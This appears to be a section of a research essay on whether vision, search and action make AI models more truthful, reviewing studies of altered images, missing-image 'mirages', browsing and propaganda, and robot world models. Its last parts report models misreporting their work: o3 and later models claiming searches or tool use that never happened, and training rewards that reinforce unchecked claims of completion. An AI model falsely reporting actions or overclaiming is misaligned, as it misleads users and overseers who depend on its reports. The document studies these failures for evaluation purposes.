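People also expect dogs to have four legs, but they see well enough to notice when one doesn't. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of images, each with a normal image and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. People saw each image for a few seconds and were right about 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. (These figures use the majority answer of 25 people, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse.) Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones.

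Poor vision can't explain all of the models' errors, however, because a warning should have changed their expectations. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Someone who took this to mean that an extra leg was as likely as not would move from the first row of the table to the last. The models' average accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues went further with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. They showed it a labelled example of a five-legged animal and said that the next animal also had an unusual number of legs. It mostly stopped answering "four", but it was right only 8% of the time. The same hints raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, so some models can use a warning if it is explicit enough.

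Someone who knows that her eyes are weak would also look again. If a second, independent look also shows five legs, the chance that there are five rises from 16% to 78%. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging images, it used them on only 30% of the questions. It answered about 52% of those questions correctly, compared with 25% overall. Because it chose when to use the tools, those questions may have differed in difficulty from the rest, but the gap is large.

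The models also seem to have the wrong expectations about which changes are likely. Dogs that have lost a leg are much more common than dogs with an extra one, so the models should accept three legs more readily than five. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite tendency across their images, with the models giving the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part was removed and 22–36% of the time when parts were added. A missing leg may be harder to notice than an extra one, though, since in ordinary photos one leg often hides behind another.

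Confidence is harder to judge. The reasoner in the example would be about 84% sure of "four". Vo and colleagues asked two models how sure they were of their answers across all the tests. o4-mini's average confidence was 85% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 98%, though both were right less than 20% of the time. Both were badly calibrated on these images, but for ordinary photos, 85% might be reasonable for a system with poor vision, while 98% would be too high.

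Even when "four" is the best guess, it leaves out something the dog's owner would want to know. A more honest reply would be "I seem to see five legs, but that's so unusual that I may have miscounted." The tests asked only for a number, so the models had little chance to say this.

### Newer models and signs of improvement

The newest proprietary models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Both models scored lower on the altered images than the best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scored 64.6%. A ranking based only on normal images would therefore not have shown a large difference in how closely the models follow the picture.

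These results may understate the accuracy users get, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of only 3.8 points, but the gain may be larger in models that can also zoom in. Companies have also released stronger models since.

There are signs of progress. GPT-5 scored 85% on chess pieces, about twice the best score among the five earlier models. The effect of size has also changed. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that larger open models fell back on the familiar answer more often than smaller ones. For example, the rate was 68% for the largest Qwen2.5-VL they tested and 53% for the smallest. In the newer open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models were more accurate on altered images and fell back on the familiar answer less. The two teams used different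 images, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model with more knowledge isn't necessarily worse at looking.

Progress also varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a set of tests from July, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93% on original images to 15% on altered ones for counting, and from 61% to 32% for medical images. But GPT-5 does not always favor the expected answer over what the image shows. On industrial images, it was more accurate on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%).

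Altered images are also close to the worst case, because they contradict expectations that are almost never wrong. Expectations about whether a stove is on are weaker. If it is on 10% of the time and a system that is 95% reliable detects a flame, the chance that it is on is 68%, so a model that weighed its evidence properly would report the flame. A vision system could therefore be useful in a kitchen even if its reports of five-legged dogs should be doubted.

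### Describing pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reported that leading models often describe images they never received. Expectations can't excuse this error, because the model has no view of the scene at all. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

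The descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and, for another question, counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked about a tissue sample, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage" because the model proceeds as if there were a picture, rather than a hallucination, which would only add a false detail to a real one.

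They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, much more often than normal results. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis based on no image at all. In this experiment they falsely stated in the prompt that there was one attachment, which made the mistake easier to make. They included no such statement in the main test of 200 questions.

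The rate depends heavily on the setting. It rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. The companies' own chat apps made the mistake less often than the same models did through developer interfaces. The 60% figure may also be too high, because another language model judged whether each reply showed doubt. When a later team checked a similar automatic judge, human labelers agreed with only about half of the cases it had flagged. That check also included replies about wrong pictures, which are harder to classify than replies about missing ones.

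OpenAI had already run a missing-image test for the GPT-5 system card, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. o3 still gave confident answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting when it couldn't do a task, so this is evidence that developers can greatly reduce the fault. But GPT-5 didn't improve on every kind of question. When Asadi and colleagues asked it to interpret a chest X-ray that they hadn't sent, it wrote a full report saying the X-ray was normal.

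### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then tested four leading models on six well-known benchmarks for visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them.

That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get half of them right, which is 71% of the score of a model that gets 70% right with the scans. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored about 48% without the images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that to 45%. The study's counts also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept slightly less than half of its accuracy on two of the medical and scientific benchmarks.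 Still, all these models did much better than chance without the images.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

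The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, so its answers could contain no information about a particular patient beyond what was in the question. If someone swapped a healthy patient's X-ray for a sick one's and kept the question, the answer would stay the same. So the model is accurate on the benchmark without tracking the truth, like the program that always says the stove is off. A hospital that chose a system by this benchmark could end up with one that doesn't use the scans.

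When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the new instruction also asked for a reason for each answer, which may have affected accuracy too. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose models by these scores would favour answering as if the image were there over saying that it is missing, much as right-or-wrong grading favours a guess over "I don't know".

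Models do use images to answer many questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of them. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67% with the images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73%. Because the three models had missed all of these questions without the images, the images must have made the difference on many of them. On MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, the scores were only 15% and 23%, close to chance for five options. The filter leaves behind questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may partly explain such low scores. But the results also suggest that a model that uses everyday pictures well can still use microscope images badly.

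### Looking inside the models

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, it may not have used the image. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states can be used to detect this while the image is present. They asked two open models the same question in several wordings. They labelled a reply "mirage-like" if removing the image left the answer the same and the wording similar. The comparison replies came from wordings where the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

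A simple classifier that read the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of reply apart. On radiology questions it was right 72–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the replies was right about 60% of the time, so the internal states held some extra information. Accuracy rose above 95% when the classifier could use the change in the internal states caused by adding the image. That is less surprising, since the labels came from comparing replies with and without the image.

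Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that the behaviour has two causes. Sometimes a model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist. If so, removing giveaway wording from training questions would help only with the first problem. They didn't alter the internal states to see whether the replies changed, so they can't yet say that what the classifier detects causes the behaviour.

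### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, look for the cause in training. A model that learns to predict answers loses little by ignoring the picture if the question already gives the answer away. They prove that the best possible model that ignores pictures has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them by exactly

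I(A; V | Q),

which is the amount of information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that 95% of the fire engines in a training set are red, and that the picture always settles the colour. For the question "What colour is the fire engine?", ignoring the picture costs about 0.29 bits. For "Is the burner on?", with half of the burners on, it costs a full bit. A training set full of questions like the first puts little pressure on a model to look. Training sets also seldom include a question with a missing or wrong picture, so nothing teaches the model what to do when that happens.

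In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported a training method that fills this gap. They first trained the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right pictures. Then they showed the model each question with its own picture, with a black image, with a wrong picture of the same kind, and with a picture from an unrelated field. The model had to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

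They tried this on ten open models, some of them several times with different random starting points, for a total of 15 runs. Before training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45–88% of the cases where they didn't. Afterwards, this fell to 3–18%. The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs show where errors remained:

| What the model received | Mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
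| Black image | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Picture from an unrelated field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| The right picture | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows that, across the four runs, the model also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of the questions that came with the right picture. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, this rose to 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers also tended to have the most refusals of valid questions. Such a model makes fewer false statements partly because it answers fewer valid questions, which makes it less useful. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered about as many questions correctly as before, so many of its refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong.

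Including wrong pictures in training mattered more than practice at refusing. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right pictures, as is usual, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%. The rate was still 77% when they added questions that no picture could answer but left out the black and wrong pictures. Adding only black images taught the model to decline when it saw one, but it still answered 92% of questions that came with a wrong picture. Even without the new training, the larger 72-billion-parameter version did somewhat better, with a rate of 28% compared with 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

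Learning to decline didn't make the model better at describing valid pictures. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56% before training and 57% after, a difference that could be chance. A model could therefore learn to notice that a photo of a dog is missing and still miscount the dog's legs when given the photo.

The method also can't catch every bad picture. A model trained this way will almost certainly report that the camera above the stove has gone dark. But if the camera freezes, an hour-old frame still shows the right stove, and nothing in it would lead the model to decline to answer unless it includes a timestamp the model can check.

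## Whether search and other tools reduce false statements

A camera gives a model live access to a scene, but the model benefits only if it interprets the picture correctly. Search is a useful comparison because it gives live access to records as text, without perception. If search alone removes most false statements, then much of what people hope to gain from giving models senses may come from current information of any kind. A web search can't find out whether a particular stove is on, but many of the questions people ask chatbots are about things somebody has already written down.

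### The same questions with and without browsing

The cleanest comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI took prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific things, such as a person or a place, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The older model o3 then listed the factual claims in each answer and used its own browsing tool to mark each one as true, false or unsure.

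When gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, could not browse the web, OpenAI counted between 1.1% and 3.7% of its claims as false. With browsing on, the range was 0.7% to 1.0%. The table compares these results with o3's.

| Prompts | GPT-5, no browsing | GPT-5, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
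| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of GPT-5's and o3's false claims. On broad concepts, it removed about a third of GPT-5's and a quarter of o3's. We would expect this if models learn widely discussed ideas well from training text but have to guess at details like birthdays, which may appear there only once. It also fits Reynolds's prediction that retrieval should help most when what's missing is a record. For the small model o4-mini, browsing cut the rate of false claims in biographies from 37.7% to 5.1%, but the rate on broad concepts rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.1%.

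The table also shows that GPT-5 without browsing made fewer false claims than o3 with browsing on all three sets of prompts. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute this to any one change in training, but whatever OpenAI changed reduced false claims more than giving o3 a browser did.

These percentages are error rates per claim, and a reader of a whole biography is more likely to encounter an error. If each biography contained 50 claims and errors were independent, about 85% of biographies would contain at least one false claim at a 3.7% error rate, and about 40% would at 1.0%.

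The error rates measured with browsing may also be too low. If a model copies a wrong date from a website, the grader may consult the same website and mark the date as true.

Error rates were higher in real conversations. On prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic, with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. This test also used a different grader. People agreed with its verdicts only 75% of the time, although OpenAI thinks the grader was more often right when they disagreed.

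OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's report, browsing lowered the model's hallucination rate from 10.9% to 5.8%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The two sources' rates probably differ because they count different things. Aigazine reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contained a major error, while 0.8% of its individual claims were wrong. If the 10.9% also refers to responses, browsing cut the share of responses with a major error by nearly half.

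VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, hallucinated less than its predecessor in fields such as medicine and law, by 26.8% when it used the web and by 19.7% when it relied on its own knowledge. The ratio of errors with the web to errors without it therefore fell by about 9% (0.732/0.803 ≈ 0.91). Browsing had become somewhat more useful, though these figures don't show how useful it was to begin with. OpenAI says that the new model was better at balancing what it finds online with what it already knows.

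OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Neither set of results separates answers with browsing from answers without it, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better searching. The effect of search on long-established facts may well have shrunk, since newer models recall more of them, but better recall can't replace search for events after a model's training ended.

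### Recall, search and pictures

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests several developers' models on recall, search and image questions separately. These scores are from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025). The last column gives scores for long answers that must stick to a supplied document.

| Model | Recall | Search | Image questions | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
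| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 41.5% | 58.3% |

Search appears to reduce the differences in models' performance. Among the 15 models Cheng and colleagues tested, the best and worst scores were 61 points apart on recall but only 24 on search. GPT-5 mini scored low on recall but nearly as high on search as models with much better recall.

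We can't measure the benefit of search by subtracting one column from another, because each test has its own questions. The recall questions are also unusually hard, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those that a group of open models struggled with. When Claude Opus 4.5 missed a recall question, accuracy alone doesn't show whether it gave a false answer or declined to answer.

No model scored above 47% on the image questions. To pass, an answer had to cover the essential facts and contradict neither the picture nor what is known about its subject. One question asked what an old locomotive was and when it was introduced. The model identified it correctly but gave the date as 1939 instead of 1949. The picture was enough to identify the locomotive, but the model needed a record of the date. In another case, a model described an artist's name as white text inside a mural, when the name was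 in black text below the mural. No search would have corrected that error.

The image scores may be too low. When Cheng and colleagues had human annotators check the automatic judge, the annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it had flagged. Still, the low scores fit the evidence from altered photographs that models don't always use what a picture shows.

The document scores measure how well a model uses a source it already has. o3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on search, but the judges accepted only 36% of its answers about supplied documents, compared with 62% of Claude's. A model that is good at finding short facts can still write long answers that go beyond what its source supports.

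Models have also become much better at answering questions from memory. In the paper that introduced AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a net score of 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. On the harder October version, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 48, six points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the test measures what models remember, search doesn't explain this progress.

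A model can also make fewer false statements by declining to answer more often, even if its knowledge barely changes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI ran without web access, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

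### More answers, more of them false

Search can increase the number of false statements a model makes, because it gives the model fewer reasons to decline to answer. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports an audit of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero.

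The last two rows of this table follow from NewsGuard's figures:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

Among the prompts they answered, the chatbots' rate of false claims rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller rise than the one from 18% to 35% across all prompts. If they had answered the prompts they declined in 2024 and been wrong just as often, their overall rate would have been eight percentage points higher, which is about half of the overall rise. The other nine points would come from worse answers.

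But they may have declined the harder prompts. If they handled the rest exactly as before and got 55% of the newly answered ones wrong, that would account for the whole rise. We can't tell from the overall figures which happened.

The chatbots also gave more answers that didn't repeat the false claim, so whether they got worse depends on how much harm a false answer does. If we give one point for each such answer and take off one for each false claim, the score per hundred prompts falls only from 33 to 30. If we take off three points for each false claim, it falls from −3 to −40. The higher penalty may be more reasonable for propaganda, because a reader can look elsewhere after getting no answer but may stop looking after getting a false one.

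NewsGuard blames web search. In 2024, chatbots often declined to answer questions about recent events because their training data ended before those events. A year later, they could search the web, but they treated unreliable websites as credible, including some that Russian disinformation networks had set up to mislead them. This explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't isolate the effect of search, because developers changed much else about their chatbots that year. Questions about false news stories are also close to the worst case for search, because when a story is new, the pages that best match the question may be the ones spreading it.

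### What chatbots do with bad sources

A more recent test gave a better result. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard questioned six popular chatbots, all with internet access, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They asked two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, such as whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had.

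On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. One story, from outlets aligned with the Kremlin, blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR notes that other audits by NewsGuard and by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found a similar range of failure rates.

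NPR's test doesn't establish that chatbots improved on the 35% found in the 2025 audit, because that audit covered ten chatbots and different stories, and NPR included only propaganda from three countries.

The comparison with search engines is more informative. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story, and a chatbot as failing if its answer didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often, but they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. So their advantage probably came less from finding better pages than from how they used the pages they found. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

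AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots and failed to challenge the stories more often than ordinary search results did. Google's and Microsoft Bing's summaries both had access to search results, but Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many answers NPR counted as failures included useful context and links. Those objections may be fair when judging the products as a whole, but they don't explain why some systems with web access did so much better than others.

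Search can lead a model to repeat a false claim even when its answer includes a caveat. The researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video impersonating the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation, so someone who read only the beginning would have believed the claim and thought *Le Point* had reported it.

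Better use of the same sources can improve an answer. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually do better if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. The available sources also matter. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Wack and others also found that models may do much better on these stories later, once fact-checking articles have entered their training data.

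A citation doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the answer. NPR describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated. The rest lacked a citation, so many may have been true, but readers couldn't check them from the links provided.

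Search therefore makes a model truth-tracking only in a limited sense. A chatbot that searches for the monastery responds to what people have published about the attack. If the facts had been different, its answer would have changed only if those reports had changed too. Reporters and investigators make the reports depend on the facts by examining the site, though propagandists try to prevent this. A live camera wouldn't necessarily replace the reporters and investigators, since a picture of a damaged roof doesn't show who fired the shell.

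Live access to records therefore works very well when a model lacks information that reliable people have written down. The fall in false claims in biographies is the best evidence of this. When the records are missing or false, access gives the model more material for a wrong answer, and the result depends on whether it can judge sources and reports when it finds no good ones.

### Searches that never happened

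All of this assumes that a model which says it has searched has really done so. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 claimed to have used tools when it hadn't. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that o3 would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken. (False reports of completed work are a wider problem, of which invented searches are one kind.)

Falsely claiming to have searched for an answer can do more harm than guessing, because the claim gives the reader a reason to believe the answer. A user who reads "The museum closes at five" may check, but "I looked at the museum's website, and it closes at five" makes checking seem unnecessary.

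OpenAI suggests that training can cause this behaviour. If the people or programs grading a model's answers can't tell a real search from an invented one, they may give a high reward to a confident answer that mentions a search. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks in which the browsing tool was switched off or returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3.

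Later cards report similar or better results, though the tests may have changed between them. When every call to the browsing tool returned an error, GPT-5.1's deception rate was 9.4% and GPT-5.2's was 9.1%. In September 2026, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need search, but no search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was missing. OpenAI ran this test without the instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so users should see fewer failures.

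OpenAI also looks for the problem in ordinary use, and estimated that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. That figure covers several kinds of deception, including lying about which tools ran or what they returned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1. So a tool call in the log doesn't always mean the model used the tool to find or check the answer.

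*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "input hallucination" and "disclaiming tool results" among the failures that an automated audit tracks.

Training a model to report one kind of missing information doesn't guarantee that it will report another. GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.1 when browsing tools were broken, but worse when an image was missing. It answered anyway in 54% of missing-image cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1, and in 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over declining to answer.

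When a search fails, the error message is in the model's input. If the model then misreports the search, more access to the world wouldn't correct the error, because the model already has the relevant information, which it lacks when asked for an unknown birthday. Software can catch some of these false reports by comparing each mention of a search with the log of tool calls. This would reveal that a search never ran, but not that an answer ignored what a real search found.

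## Whether acting and seeing the results corrects false beliefs

When an AI system acts, it can observe what happens, whereas a search finds only what somebody has written. A robot that reaches for a missing kettle closes its gripper on air, and a program with a serious bug crashes. The case for embodiment relies on such results to correct mistakes, including ones that nobody has written about. But they make a system more truthful only if it uses them to change what it says as well as what it does, and many of the experiments measure only what it does.

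### Plans for things that aren't there

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 language models could give a robot plans that fit the room it was in. It used 2,574 prompts set in two simulated homes, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and the model had to write goals for the robot, such as "washing machine: on". The researchers then created mismatches between the task and the scene. In the most severe kind, they replaced all the listed objects with those from an unrelated scene, so a model told to wash clothes might be given a list with only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

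The table shows the share of objects in the models' goals that weren't in the scene, for VirtualHome.

| Model | Original prompts | Some needed objects missing | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 31.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

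The models received the scene as text, so the study tests whether they use evidence they already have more than whether they can sense anything. Some mentioned the problem and carried on, including a small reasoning model that wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then included it anyway because the task implied there was one. More reasoning could even increase the errors, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which invented 36.0% of its objects when it reasoned step by step and 18.4% when it didn't. A camera would not have fixed these errors, because the list was already accurate.

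When a task is impossible, the right response is to write no goals. Among answers that invented nothing, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote no goals 74% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 19%. In the rest, the models wrote goals using what was available. For example, when the washing machine was missing, one plan was to turn on the shower.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried giving feedback in a second written message. One version said only that the answer didn't fit the scene, and the other named the invented objects. The next table shows how many of the missing objects Llama 3 8B still mentioned.

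| Mismatch | No feedback | General feedback | Invented objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task mentions an irrelevant missing object | 60.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| All needed objects are missing | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |

A message that named the objects worked perfectly when the model could leave out a stray microwave and still write a plan, but less well when leaving out the objects left nothing to plan. A failed grasp is probably more like a general message than one that names the objects, because it shows that something went wrong but not which belief was false.

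The researchers tested images only with irrelevant missing objects. Three small vision-language models did slightly worse with a picture alone than with the list alone, and best with both. Adding the picture to the list reduced mentions of missing objects by five to nine percentage points, even though the list already gave the answer. No robot carried out any of the plans, so the study doesn't show what a model would do after failing to find the washing machine.

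### Predicting success after a miss

World models of the kind LeCun wants learn from actions and their results, so they should be able to predict that a bad grasp will fail. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldOracle* with seven models that generate video. Each model received the opening view of a scene and the exact movements of a real robot or human hand, then generated a video predicting what would happen. The researchers compared the prediction with footage of what happened. About 40% of the attempts in the main set of recordings failed. In one failed attempt, a gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the predicted video showed it picking the fruit up.

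On the AgiBot G2 robot, the best model met 73% of the criteria for physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup. Over complete episodes of about two minutes, it met 60%, and the other four models tested on that robot met between 33% and 42%. A model could follow the arm's path closely and still get the grasp wrong. The models made these errors even though about a fifth of the AgiBot training attempts had failed or gone badly. Duan and colleagues had included those attempts so that the models wouldn't learn that every action succeeds.

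The models saw no real footage after the opening view, so the benchmark tests what they learned from earlier results. A robot that kept its camera on might detect the error.

A model can score low on outcomes by predicting too many failures or too many successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, directly measured the bias toward predicting success. They altered the movements in successful simulator demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, then ran the altered versions and recorded which failed. A model with extra training on ordinary data rated 80% of 484 failures as likely successes. Training on the altered runs as well cut this to 30–43% in four separately trained models. On a real robot arm moving a cup, the share of failures for which the model predicted a success-like image fell from 90% to 33%.

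A model can achieve this kind of improvement by predicting failure more often, and to some extent that happened. In the version that reached 30%, the share of real successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. But the model also got better at telling successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it rated the success higher about 74% of the time, up from 50%. On a different set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures, so its ratings gave almost no information about which attempts had succeeded.

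The most interesting result for the theory of action is that models separated successes from failures better after training on altered demonstrations than after training on the same number of the robot's own failures. The gap between the average ratings of successes and failures was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a success and changes only the action, so the model can learn that the action made the difference. The robot that pressed a switch to work out the kitchen's wiring had the same advantage.

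This supports the claim that experimenting improves predictions, but it isn't evidence about truthfulness, because the models in both studies produced videos and ratings rather than statements. Better predictions didn't make the simulated robot more successful at its tasks. It completed 96.6% of them after the new training and 96.8% after ordinary training.

### Code, tests and the report at the end

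Running a program is also an action, and its feedback is unusually quick and clear. Developers use this feedback in post-training. A model might write eight versions of a program, which software then runs against a set of tests. If two versions pass and earn one point each, and the other six earn zero, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two passing versions more likely, since they scored above the average, and the other six less likely. This can correct an error that every human rater would have missed, because the reward depends on what the program does, not how it looks.

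Feedback from tests corrects only the errors that the tests trigger. Suppose a timer has to switch a stove off after 30 minutes, and the tests start it at 10:00 and 18:00. A version that fails whenever the 30 minutes run past midnight still passes both tests and earns the full reward. A proof checker can do better, because one proof can cover every starting time. But it checks only the theorem it is given, and if that theorem assumes the clocks never change, the stove may stay on for an extra hour on the night the clocks go back.

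The tests also don't cover what the model tells the user about its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training often gives one reward to everything a model writes during a task, so it can reinforce steps that nobody checked. If a passing version of the timer comes with the sentence "I also ran it overnight", the training makes that sentence more likely too, true or not. The paper suggests that graders may even prefer a false claim of completeness to an admission that work remains. It didn't test whether this causes agents to overclaim, though OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3's invented actions.

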